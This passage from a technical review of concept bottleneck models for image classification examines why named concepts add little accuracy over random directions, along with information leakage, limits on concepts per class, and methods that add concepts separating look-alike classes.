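Some of the label-free CBM's accuracy gap comes from the penalty that keeps the number of weights per class small. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed it, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.8 on CIFAR-100, 4.6 on Places365 and 2.1 on ImageNet, and stayed about the same on CUB. On Places365, this left a gap of only 0.3 points, so the concept scores contained nearly all the information the black-box model used, but 25 to 35 weights per class weren't enough to extract it.

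A short formula made of the network's own unnamed features was even less accurate on Places365, at 38.5%. Short formulas made of concept scores were also more accurate on both CIFAR datasets, but slightly less accurate on CUB and ImageNet. Short formulas therefore lower accuracy with or without concepts, and concepts sometimes reduce the loss.

### Stable accuracy with a growing list

The label-free CBM keeps its gap below about 5 points partly by using more concepts. It uses 128 for CIFAR-10 and 4,505 for ImageNet, a 35-fold increase for a hundredfold increase in classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports label-free lists of 143 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100, which are slightly longer than those in the trained models, presumably because they were taken before the last filter was applied. CUB's list is short because Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 only for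 the important features of each bird.

Generated concept lists grow more slowly than the number of classes because classes share concepts. LaBo is an exception. It has 50 concepts per class, so its list grows in proportion, from 500 concepts for CIFAR-10 to 50,000 for ImageNet.

Whether adding classes makes the explanation harder to read depends on what we want to know. The label-free formula for a single class has about 30 weights whether there are ten classes or a thousand. To see why the model chose one class over another, we need the weights for both, or about 60. But checking the whole model means reading about 300 weights for CIFAR-10 and 34,550 for ImageNet.

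LaBo's formulas are much longer because its final layer gives every concept a positive weight for every class. For ImageNet, that is 50,000 weights per class. Since no weight can be negative, a sofa can't count against "bedroom" as it did in the scene classifier's explanation.

Removing the penalty from the label-free CBM has a similar effect on readability. In one example, the model without the penalty classified a toy poodle as a miniature poodle with 96% confidence. The ten largest contributions included "a poodle", which is true of both breeds, and "a marshmallow". Together, these ten explained almost none of the decision, which came mostly from the combined effect of 4,512 other concepts.

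Much of a long concept list adds little accuracy. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo's accuracy was 79.0% with one concept per class, 83.8% with five and 85.7% with fifty. A method that adds concepts one at a time, such as AnyBottle, could therefore avoid much of the growth in list length.

Debole and colleagues kept the list short by giving every method the same 112 bird concepts that human annotators had used. The label-free CBM then identified species with an F1 score of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 of a CBM trained on human labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed species and false alarms.) LaBo scored only 0.27. Debole and colleagues attribute this mainly to its encoder, which, unlike the other models' encoders, had not been trained on birds. LaBo's low score therefore doesn't show how much it depends on a long list.

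Even where the species predictions remained accurate, the concepts were poor. The label-free CBM's concept scores had an agreement of 0.25 with the human labels, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary CBM. The paper describes this measure as the AUC, but a true AUC of 0.25 would be worse than guessing, so we should probably rely only on which model scored higher.

### What the generated phrases contain

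Some generated concepts that pass the filters can't be seen in a photograph. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in the label-free list for birds, and "song is a trill" in LaBo's. They also found a LaBo concept about being named after the painter Grandma Moses.

CLIP can still give such phrases useful scores. It has learned from captions, so "a loud, harsh cry" may score highly for birds that people often describe as noisy. This is leakage, because the score then measures how much the bird looks like one of those species.

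Yang and colleagues had people check the five highest-weighted concepts for each of 20 classes per dataset, or for every class in datasets with fewer than 20. These raters judged 4.8% of the concepts non-visual and 8.0% nonsensical, and 10.2% contained words they didn't know. On average, they thought a concept applied to only 24% of the ten images they saw from the class it was meant to describe, and to 14% of the ten images that CLIP scored highest on it. The low resolution of the CIFAR images explains some of this, but the results fit poorly with Yang and colleagues' description of the concepts as largely factual.

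The label-free CBM did better in a similar study. For each of the model's 4,505 concepts, raters saw the ten highest-scoring ImageNet photographs, and in 76.4% of ratings they agreed that the name matched the images. The filter that removes concepts the network can't imitate may have helped. The question was also easier, since raters judged the ten images together instead of one by one.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a list. On ImageNet, LaBo was 84.0% accurate with phrases from GPT-3, 84.1% with phrases from Wikipedia and 83.9% with dictionary definitions, although people rated GPT-3's phrases as much better descriptions. The label-free CBM was 72.0% accurate on ImageNet with GPT-3's list and 71.5% with concepts from ConceptNet, a database of associations between words. ConceptNet has little on names like "great white shark", so Oikarinen and colleagues looked up "great", "white"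 and "shark" separately. On CUB, however, accuracy with ConceptNet was only 2.2%, because it couldn't supply concepts for names such as "groove-billed ani".

The explanation also depends on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a new concept list for ImageNet, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but the explanations of the same images had different concepts or weights.

Even accurate descriptions may not distinguish similar classes. Both methods ask the language model about one class at a time, so the answers describe a bird but not how it differs from its closest relative. In CBM-Suite's explanations, "a pinkish breast" is among the five most important concepts for both the bay-breasted warbler and the purple finch. For the blue-winged warbler, four of the top five concepts describe a yellow head or body, which many other warblers also have.

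Even with few classes, concepts can repeat because the classes are similar. In a dataset with seven kinds of skin lesion, LaBo's top three concepts for melanoma and for ordinary moles both include "dark brown or black".

LaBo's selection procedure tries to avoid concepts that many classes share, but it does little to separate close neighbours. Let p(y|c) be the share of concept c's total CLIP score that belongs to class y. The procedure favours concepts with a high value of

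D(c) = Σᵧ p(y|c)·ln p(y|c).

With 200 classes, a concept that applies equally to all of them scores −5.3, and a concept that applies to only one scores 0. A concept that applies equally to two sparrows and to no other bird scores −0.7. That is 87% of the way from −5.3 to 0, even though the concept doesn't help tell the two sparrows apart.

Oikarinen and colleagues identify missing concepts as one cause of their model's errors, such as mistaking a barn spider for a European garden spider. They suggest that telling two species of snake apart may require fine patterns that are hard to put into words. If so, asking a language model for a longer list of concepts wouldn't necessarily help.

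### When the concept names don't matter

Tapli and colleagues explain why accuracy depends so little on the wording of the concepts. The label-free CBM applies two linear steps in a row, and these are equivalent to a single one:

W_F·(W꜀·f(x)) = (W_F·W꜀)·f(x) = W·f(x).

The model can therefore act as an ordinary linear classifier on the network's features. On ImageNet, it turns 2,048 features into 4,505 concept scores, so the scores can hold all the information in the features, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. Their linear CBM was more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100 even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters.

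The penalty on the weights limits which classifiers the model can imitate, but evidently not enough to make the concept names affect its accuracy. The scores for real concepts may still be right. If a score does track yellow heads, a formula that uses it is a reasonable explanation, but we can't infer from the model's accuracy that the score tracks them.

Their solution is to compute the concept scores with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the model no longer reduces to a single linear step. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 25 points lower with random strings than with GPT-3's concepts. It was still about 60% with random strings, where guessing would get 1%, so a lot of class information can pass through meaningless concepts even in the non-linear model.

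Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to test a concept list before training a CBM. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert these scores into probabilities pⱼ that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ·ln pⱼ.

The entropy H is 4.61 if all 100 concepts respond equally. A lower value means that a few concepts respond much more strongly than the rest, which the researchers take as a sign that the list suits the images. The table shows the average entropy when SAIL scored the concepts.

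| Concept list | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts chosen for the dataset | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Terms from Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The test clearly separates relevant from irrelevant lists for everyday objects and scenes, but much less clearly for birds. An entropy of 3.08 corresponds to about 22 equally strong concepts out of 100, and 4.31 corresponds to about 74.

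The separation also depends on the vision-language model. In Tapli and colleagues' results, the relevant list has the lowest entropy in only eight of twelve combinations of dataset and model, although they describe the separation as consistent across models. With CLIP, which both the label-free CBM and LaBo rely on, the terms from Roman law scored better than the relevant concepts for both birds and scenes.

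The test can also pass a list that doesn't separate similar classes. Suppose pictures of two sparrow species both produce high scores for "streaked breast" and "conical beak" and low scores for everything else. The entropy is low, so the list passes, even though its concepts don't distinguish the two species. A version of the test that averages the scores over each class has the same problem, because it still evaluates each class separately.

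Making the model non-linear lowers accuracy. On ImageNet100, with a ResNet-50 and SAIL, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.3%, against a ceiling of 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy with distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. The final layer of the CBM learns from both the true labels and the class scores of a black-box linear classifier. Unlike the true labels, those scores also show which other classes are likely under the black-box model.

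Distillation raised accuracy on ImageNet100 to 85.5%, closing about a third of the gap. On Places365, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, closing only about an eighth of the gap to the 47.3% ceiling. Distillation changes only the final layer, so it can't add information to the concept scores, but it can help that layer make better use of them, including any leaked information. Tapli and colleagues say the distilled models still need testing for leakage.

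The remaining gap of 11.9 points on Places365 is more than twice the label-free CBM's gap of 4.9 points, although both models use a ResNet-50. The 4.9-point gap may therefore understate what is lost when predictions have to depend on the named concepts, but the 11.9-point gap may overstate it, since SAIL also produced a much wider gap than SigLIP on ImageNet100.

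## Random concepts that classify nearly as well as named ones

Tapli and colleagues' random strings still went through a vision-language model, which could have found some pattern in the letters. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) removed the text. They gave trained networks a concept layer, the part of a CBM that turns a network's features into concept scores, but filled it with random numbers. Each "concept" was a random direction in the network's feature space, with no name. They trained only the final layer, which predicts the class from the scores.

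On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. Models with named concepts, which came from GPT-3, ConceptNet or a collection of labelled images called Broden, did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. The results for CIFAR-10 and birds were similar.

As with the random strings, this makes high accuracy, even on hundreds of classes, poor evidence that the named concepts explain the predictions, though it doesn't show that the concepts are wrong.

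### How the final layer recovers the features

Each random score is a different mixture of the network's features, and enough mixtures together preserve nearly everything in them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives an idea of how many are enough. In the form that appears in *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017), the squared distance between every two of n points can stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value if the number of directions q satisfies

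q ≥ 8 ln n / ε².

This bound depends on the logarithm of the number of points and not on the number of features. Suppose each point is the average of one class's images, and we let squared distances change by up to half. Then 100 classes need 148 directions and 1,000 classes need 222. Preserving the distances between all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 within the same tolerance takes 347. The number of random directions needed therefore grows slowly as classes are added.

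The lemma covers only a fixed set of images. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to new images by assuming that a network's features lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The number of random directions needed then depends mainly on the dimension of the surface, and a flexible enough final layer can undo the mixing.

If the surface is flat, a linear final layer can undo it exactly. Let the features be a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. The random scores are c = Pa = PUz. With at least m random directions, the columns of PU are almost certainly independent, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z from c. If the black-box model's class scores are Wa, then

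Wa = [W·U·(PU)⁺]·c.

The bracket contains only fixed numbers, which the final layer can use as its weights.

For example, suppose a network has three features and the third is always the sum of the first two, so m is 2. The network chooses the first of two sparrows when a₁ − a₂ is above zero. Take two arbitrary scores:

c₁ = 2a₁ + 3a₂ − a₃ and c₂ = 2a₁ + a₃.

Because a₃ = a₁ + a₂, these equal a₁ + 2a₂ and 3a₁ + a₂, which gives

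a₁ − a₂ = 0.6c₂ − 0.8c₁.

A photograph with features 3, 1 and 4 has scores c₁ = 5 and c₂ = 10, and 0.6c₂ − 0.8c₁ = 6 − 4 = 2, which equals the first feature minus the second (3 − 1). A photograph with features 1, 3 and 4 has scores of 7 and 6, and the same formula gives 3.6 − 5.6 = −2, which equals 1 − 3. The two scores reproduce every decision. Calling c₁ "conical beak" and c₂ "streaked breast" gives a plausible explanation of how the model tells the sparrows apart, although neither name has anything to do with its score.

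Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a related result that doesn't need the features to lie on a smaller surface. With k random concepts and d features, the expected squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

λ(1 − k/d)·‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The threshold k = d is the same for ten classes as for a thousand.

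However, lists of generated concepts tend to grow with the number of classes, so they are more likely to pass the threshold when there are many classes. The label-free CBM passes it for Places365 and ImageNet, but not for birds, where it has 211 concepts and the network has 512 features. Accuracy is therefore least useful for judging the concepts in some of the classifiers with the most classes.

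Using more concepts leaves more room for leakage but does not necessarily increase it. In experiments on synthetic data, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports generally lower leakage estimates with 200 concepts than with 50, perhaps because a longer list of relevant concepts leaves less additional information for the scores to leak. This is only weak evidence, because some of the estimates were negative, which should be impossible.

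### A test where the true rule is known

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept scores mean what their names suggest. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The dataset has 36 classes, and the concepts determine the class completely, so missing concepts can't cause errors.

They predicted the class from the same concept scores in two ways. One used a final layer trained on the scores, as in an ordinary CBM. The other used the true rule from concepts to classes, which works only if the score for "striped" really measures stripes.

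| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels on out-of-distribution images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, with 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labelled by VLG-CBM's method | 85% | 100% | 4% |

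The out-of-distribution images included abstract patterns that shared a concept with the objects but looked quite different. The scores were 98% accurate on such patterns, but much less accurate on the objects. The trained layer could still use the scores, because a score that is consistently wrong is informative. For example, if the score for "striped" is high for blue squares, the trained layer can treat a high score as a sign of a blue square.

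VLG-CBM's 4% is barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The method uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to look for each concept in the training images. The detector learned from natural photographs, while Elements consists of geometric shapes on a white background, and it often missed concepts. The concept accuracy of 85% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "absent" would be right at least 70% of the time. Each object has only three concepts, and it takes at least ten to form 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture.

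Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they largely cancelled out in training. But the detector's mistakes depended on what was in the picture, so the concept layer learned them.

The 4% is not an estimate of how VLG-CBM performs on photographs. Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with human labels on birds. The detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct.

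Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling methods by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features. Grounding DINO did slightly better than CLIP on this measure, even though the model trained on its labels did far worse under the true rule. The true rule seems the better test, but nobody knows it for most real datasets.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed rule on real images. GPT-4 lists each class's concepts, and the model scores a class by adding up their probabilities. Two sparrow species with identical lists therefore always tie, as they should. But the training also rewards the concept layer for predicting the right class, and it labels each image only with concepts from its class's list. The layer can therefore still recognise the class first and infer the concepts from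 it, as with the class-level labels for birds.

### Limiting the concepts per class

To remedy this, Srivastava and colleagues limit how many scores the final layer can combine. Rebuilding a network's features usually takes many random scores, so a model that can use only a few per class should need scores that are individually useful. They measure how many scores a model uses with the NEC, the average number of non-zero weights per class, and compare models at an NEC of 5 so that a user can check every concept behind a decision. To reach an NEC of 5, they start with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights, relax it until the NEC is close to 5, and then delete the smallest remaining weights.

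Showing only the five largest weights of a longer formula leaves out weights that affect its predictions. In models trained without a limit on the number of weights, deleting all but the top five for each bird species changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's.

The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The ceilings are the black-box accuracies from the label-free CBM's comparison, which used the same networks.

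| Dataset | Classes | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% | 70.1% |
| CUB | 200 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Places365 | 365 | 17.6% | about 38% | 41.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% | 76.1% |

With 25 to 35 concepts per class, the label-free CBM stayed within about 5 points of the ceiling on all five datasets. With five concepts per class, the gap was still about 5 points on the ten-class dataset, but it grew to 11 for scenes, 14 for CIFAR-100, 16 for ImageNet and 23 for birds, whose classes are the most alike.

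VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds comes within a point of the ceiling, but De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that much of this accuracy doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. VLG-CBM's detector searches each training image only for concepts on the list for that image's class, so a concept on only one species' list works almost as a label for that species.

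Replacing the concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" still gave close to black-box accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. When the detector searched every image for every real concept instead, accuracy with about five concepts per prediction was 69.1%. The explanations could also be odd. For a great grey shrike, the three largest contributions came from the absence of red shoulders, a stocky body and a "large black spider".

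A low NEC therefore limits the number of scores but not how much class information each one carries. Almudévar and colleagues address this with a training penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent, so the score can carry less information about anything else.

On birds, random directions classified 68.9% of the photographs correctly, 15 points more than the label-free CBM, although only five directions count towards each species on average. The underlying network had been trained on the same 200 species, so its features probably already grouped the photographs by species. With CLIP's image encoder, which had no such training, random directions reached only 25.4%.

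### Whether a tight budget reveals a loss or causes one

The label-free CBM's gap on birds grows from 2 points to 23 when the budget shrinks, even though the species and the network stay the same. The named concepts may never have distinguished the species well, and leaked information may have made up for this under the larger budget. It may also be that five concepts are too few to separate a species from all its neighbours, even if every score is accurate.

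Some of the loss comes from limiting the number of concepts. The explanation of "bedroom" in *ELUDE* used 37 concepts, many of them to rule out other rooms, and a limit of five would remove most of those. Random directions also lose more accuracy under a tight limit when there are many classes. With CLIP's encoder, their average accuracy over limits from 5 to 30 was higher than their accuracy at 5 by 10 points for CIFAR-10 and 22 points for ImageNet. Random directions have no meaning, so poor concept names can't explain this difference.

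NEC can also be too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. De Santis and colleagues point out that very different images in one class, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, may need different concepts.

They therefore propose counting concepts separately for each decision. A concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight. Their measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total. A class can then have many non-zero weights, as long as only a few matter for a typical image.

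The paper's own model takes its concepts from inside a black-box network. The table shows how far the model's accuracy falls below the network's under each limit.

| Dataset | Classes | Gap at NEC of 5 | Gap at NCC of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 10.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Birds | 200 | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4.9 points | 4.0 points |

The gap is largest for the dataset with the fewest classes. About a third of it disappears with the less rigid limit, so that part came from the way NEC counts concepts. The lesion classes are also very unequal in size, which may explain some of the rest.

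But weaknesses in the concepts can also be easier to see on a tight budget. De Santis and colleagues had used GPT-4.1 to name and label the concepts. When they switched to an open-source model, it produced more generic names, many nearly identical, and the ImageNet list shrank from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 15 points at an NCC of 5, but by only 5 points on average over budgets from 5 to 30. The classes, network and budgets were the same, so the poorer concepts must be responsible, though these had less accurate labels as well as less specific names.

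On birds, the same switch lowered accuracy by only 2 points at an NCC of 5. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may have kept accuracy high, since separating 200 species may take much less information than separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Comparing named concepts with random directions at the same budget partly controls for the loss that the budget itself causes. At an NEC of 5, the label-free CBM covers 78% of the distance from random directions to the ceiling on CIFAR-10, 67% on CIFAR-100, about 65% on Places365 and 54% on ImageNet. On birds, it falls below random directions. Excluding birds, named concepts contribute less as the number of classes grows. However, the networks also differ between datasets, as does the number of random directions the final layer could choose from, which ranged from 1,024 for the CIFAR datasets to 4,096 for ImageNet.

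## Adding concepts that tell neighbouring classes apart

The proposed fix for weak concept lists is to choose concepts that distinguish classes from each other, rather than concepts that describe each class separately. For example, if we prompt a language model to describe a sparrow and then, separately, a wren, it may produce "small" and "brown" both times. A classifier that relies on those two concepts can't tell the birds apart. If we instead prompt the language model for differences between the two birds, it can identify the sparrow's conical bill, which the wren lacks.

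Which concept is useful depends on the comparison. A goldfinch also has a conical bill, but it is yellow.

| | Brown | Conical bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes |
| Wren | yes | no |
| Goldfinch | no | yes |

"Brown" separates the sparrow from the goldfinch but not from the wren, and "conical bill" separates it from the wren but not from the goldfinch. Together, the two concepts distinguish all three birds. If the classifier reads each concept correctly 90% of the time, as in the made-up case with ten concepts, adding "conical bill" raises accuracy on sparrows and wrens from 50% to 90%.

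### Asking about the classes a model confuses

*Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, 2023) uses these three birds to introduce a method for CLIP. CLIP first compares each photograph with a plain caption for every class and keeps the best-matching classes, usually ten. GPT-3.5 then writes captions that state visible differences between each pair of these classes. Finally, CLIP uses the new captions to choose among the remaining classes. The method needs no labelled photographs.

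For two species of albatross, GPT-3.5 gave the black-footed albatross a yellow bill and the Laysan albatross a pink one. (Adult black-footed albatrosses actually have dark bills, so bill colour does separate the species, but half of the description is wrong.)

Across 12 datasets, the captions about differences gave an average accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher than ordinary generated descriptions did, using the larger of two encoders. Much of that average comes from a 14-point gain on a dataset of satellite images in ten classes. Accuracy there was 56.8% with class names alone, 46.7% with ordinary descriptions, and 60.6% with the captions about differences. On the other 11 datasets, the average gain was about 1.4 points.

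Esfandiarpoor and Bach also ran a control to isolate the effect of the differences, comparing captions about separating features with captions about other features of the same classes. They used about 80 rewordings of each so that the number of captions wouldn't affect the result. CLIP was more accurate with the captions about separating features on all nine datasets in this test, by up to 2.6 points, and by 1.4 points for the 200 bird species. This is good evidence that separating features help CLIP, but the gain is small.

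A description can be correct and still not separate two classes. Esfandiarpoor and Bach checked a sample of the descriptions that Llama 2, a smaller language model, wrote for the satellite images. About 82% of the descriptions were correct, but only 19% of the pairs of descriptions helped to tell the two classes apart. After they trained Llama 2 on GPT-3.5's answers, the figures rose to 91% and 48%.

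Every caption still contains the class name, so the method isn't a concept bottleneck. When CLIP matches a photograph to "a Laysan albatross, with a pink bill", we can't tell how much the bill contributed to the match.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) applies a similar idea inside a bottleneck. It prompts for features that distinguish each class from the most closely related ones, and each prompt includes training photographs and the names of those related classes. But the paper's main accuracy comparisons use LaBo's older concept lists, so they don't measure how much the contrastive prompts help.

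### How many distinctions there are

With 1,000 classes there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, too many for anyone to check. But most pairs, such as an albatross and a teapot, need no special attention. If each class has five close neighbours, the number of pairs that do ranges from 2,500, if every neighbour relation is mutual, to 5,000, if none is.

Esfandiarpoor and Bach's reported costs suggest that five neighbours per class may be too few. They paid about $0.78 per thousand questions, so asking about every pair of ImageNet classes would have cost $388. They spent $60 because they asked only about pairs that appeared together among the five best matches for some photograph. That is about 77,000 pairs, or roughly 155 rivals for each class. Five rivals may be enough for one photograph, but another photograph of the same class can have different ones.

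Many of those pairs presumably matter for only a few photographs, and one concept can distinguish the classes in many pairs. For example, "conical bill" separates sparrows from both warblers and wrens. So the number of new concepts can be much smaller than the number of pairs.

One separating concept per pair may not be enough. Suppose a different concept separates a class from each of its five neighbours, and the classifier reads each concept correctly 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all five comparisons are correct only 59% of the time. Using three concepts per neighbour and a majority vote raises this to 87%, but distinguishing the class from its neighbours then takes 15 concepts.

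### Adding a concept where errors remain

Instead of guessing which classes a model will confuse, we can train it, look at its mistakes and add concepts that correct them. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with temporary unnamed concepts. Their model computes

class scores = A·W·f(x) + B·U·f(x).

f(x) is the vector of image features from CLIP, and W holds one direction in CLIP's feature space for each named concept. U holds a few unnamed directions learned freely during training. A turns the scores for the named concepts into class scores, and B does the same for the unnamed directions. In each training step, Shang and colleagues first adjust A using the named concepts alone. They then hold A fixed and adjust B and U, so that the unnamed directions are trained to correct the errors left by the named concepts.

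The next stage replaces the unnamed directions one at a time. The replacement must help with the classification, and a penalty also pulls it towards words in a large bank of nouns and adjectives. The penalty is

1 − the average cosine similarity to the five closest words.

Nothing forces the direction to coincide with any single word, so the name it ends up with may be only approximate.

In one example, the starting concepts couldn't separate honeybees from dragonflies or hawthorns from peaches. After the procedure added "nectar" and "rough", the model classified the pictures correctly. "Rough" describes the surface of a hawthorn fruit. "Nectar" is more doubtful because it isn't normally visible in a photograph. Its score probably responds to flowers, so it would be misleading for a photograph of a dragonfly on a flower.

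The method worked well on photographs of fruit, raising accuracy from 43.6% to 66.2%. A black-box classifier on the same features reached 73.9%, so the added concepts closed about three quarters of the gap. They closed 70% of the corresponding gap on photographs of animals, but only 21% on the 200 bird species. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that building a suitable word bank for such fine-grained classes remains difficult. The procedure can't add a concept for the mark that separates two sparrow species if the bank has no word for that mark.

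Stammer and colleagues don't depend on a bank of words. The pool for *AnyBottle* consists of 8,192 visual patterns that a separate network found without labels, and the patterns get names only after selection. Each round of selection has five steps:

1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the class scores of a black-box model, called the teacher.
2. Find the 200 training images with the largest remaining mismatch.
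3. In those images, find the patches that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
4. Shortlist up to 30 patterns that respond strongly to those patches.
5. Add the pattern with the highest score, and retrain.

The score of pattern j is

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ lists how strongly the pattern responds to each image and R holds the remaining mismatch. For example, suppose the current concepts underestimate the teacher's score for "chainsaw" by 0.6 and 0.5 on two photographs, overestimate it by 0.1 on another and match it on a fourth. A toothed-chain pattern that responds equally to the two underestimated photographs scores (0.6 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.78. A sky pattern that responds to the photographs with mismatches of 0.6 and −0.1 scores (0.6 − 0.1)/√2 = 0.35. The procedure therefore adds the toothed chain.

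On a dataset of ten everyday classes, round 11 added a toothed-chain pattern that improved recognition of chainsaws, and round 15 added a pattern of small spheres that improved recognition of golf balls. Early rounds usually raised accuracy more than later ones. For skin lesions, accuracy levelled off only after 314 rounds.

The finished model can also use fewer concepts for easy images. It adds concepts in the order they were selected and stops once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a photograph of a polar bear.

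The table shows the models' accuracy relative to their teachers. It also includes a version that picked patterns at random from the same pool.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts, full method | Gap to teacher in points | Concepts, random choice | Gap to teacher in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
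| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

The full method came within about a point of its teacher, or slightly exceeded it, on four of the six datasets. But random choice did almost as well on every dataset except skin lesions, so closely matching the teacher isn't by itself evidence that the procedure found the right distinctions. On the other five datasets, the main benefit of the targeted search was a shorter list, with less than a fifth as many concepts for the everyday objects. The reduction was smallest for the flowers, the only dataset with more than 20 classes. For skin lesions, the list was slightly longer than with random choice, but the model was much more accurate.

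These gaps are also differences in accuracy, not in fidelity. Stammer and colleagues warn that because the selection follows the teacher, the concepts will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on.

### Settling the broad group first

A birdwatcher who sees a small songbird doesn't consider albatrosses. *Concept Flow Models* builds this narrowing into the model by replacing the single list of concepts with a tree. The root separates broad groups, and each later branching point has its own concepts for the classes below it.

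The procedure builds the tree from CLIP's image features. It averages the features of each class, repeatedly merges the closest groups, and then removes branching points that separate very similar groups. A language model names the remaining groups. For each branching point, a regression with an L1 penalty picks the concepts that best predict the classes.

For a photograph of a cat, the root of the tree separates animals from vehicles with concepts such as "fur texture". Another node narrows the choice to domesticated animals, and the final one uses concepts such as "sensory whiskers" to tell the cat from dogs and horses. An ordinary CBM given the same photograph also used "vehicle body paint", a concept the tree does not apply to animals.

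The tree reduces the number of concepts behind each prediction. With 400 concepts for 200 bird species, it had a reported 109 effective concepts, compared with 358 for LaBo. With 1,000 concepts for ImageNet, it had 339, compared with 868 for LaBo. Both numbers are still far above the five concepts per class that Srivastava and colleagues consider easy to check.

The trees are also very shallow, with only four branching points for birds and five for ImageNet. A tree with M classes and m branching points has M + m − 1 branches in total, so each branching point has on average about 51 branches for birds and 201 for ImageNet. Much of the work of separating look-alike classes therefore still happens in a single step.

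Adding more branching points doesn't solve this, because the same number of concepts then has to cover more decisions. In a test with ten classes and 60 random phrases as concepts, accuracy fell from 88% with one branching point to 54% with nine. With real concepts, accuracy also fell as the tree became deeper. But the tree itself barely lowers accuracy. When every branching point could use all the image features instead of a few concepts, accuracy on birds was 72.1%, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary linear classifier.

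**Recovering from an early mistake.** If a tree commits to one branch at each step, sending a songbird to the seabirds is fatal. *Concept Flow Models* instead calculates a probability for every class,

P(class) = b × (product of the probabilities along its path),

where b is a learned correction for each class. This makes some early mistakes recoverable.

Suppose the bird is a songbird, but the root gives 60% to seabirds and 40% to songbirds, and b is 1 for every class. If the songbird branch gives the correct species 95% and the seabird branch gives its top species 50%, the correct species still scores higher, at 0.38 against 0.30. But if the root gives seabirds 90%, no songbird can score above 10%, so a seabird will score highest unless the top seabird gets less than about 11% within its own branch.

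The probabilities at each branching point also add up to 100% even if the picture doesn't belong there. The concepts for seabirds can't show that a bird isn't a seabird, so the wrong branch may assign probabilities just as high as the right one does.

This appears to have happened with a photograph of a parking meter. One step gave 69.2% to everyday objects and 30.8% to structures and vehicles. The next step gave 99.2% to "reel", or 68.7% overall. If parking meters are in the structures group, the correct answer could have reached at most 30.8% before the correction, whatever the later concepts were. The path at least shows where the mistake occurred, which a single long list of concepts wouldn't.

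Softer probabilities seem to help. Each branching point has a learned setting that controls how close its probabilities are to 0 or 1, and removing this setting lowered accuracy on birds from 65.8% to 62.6%.

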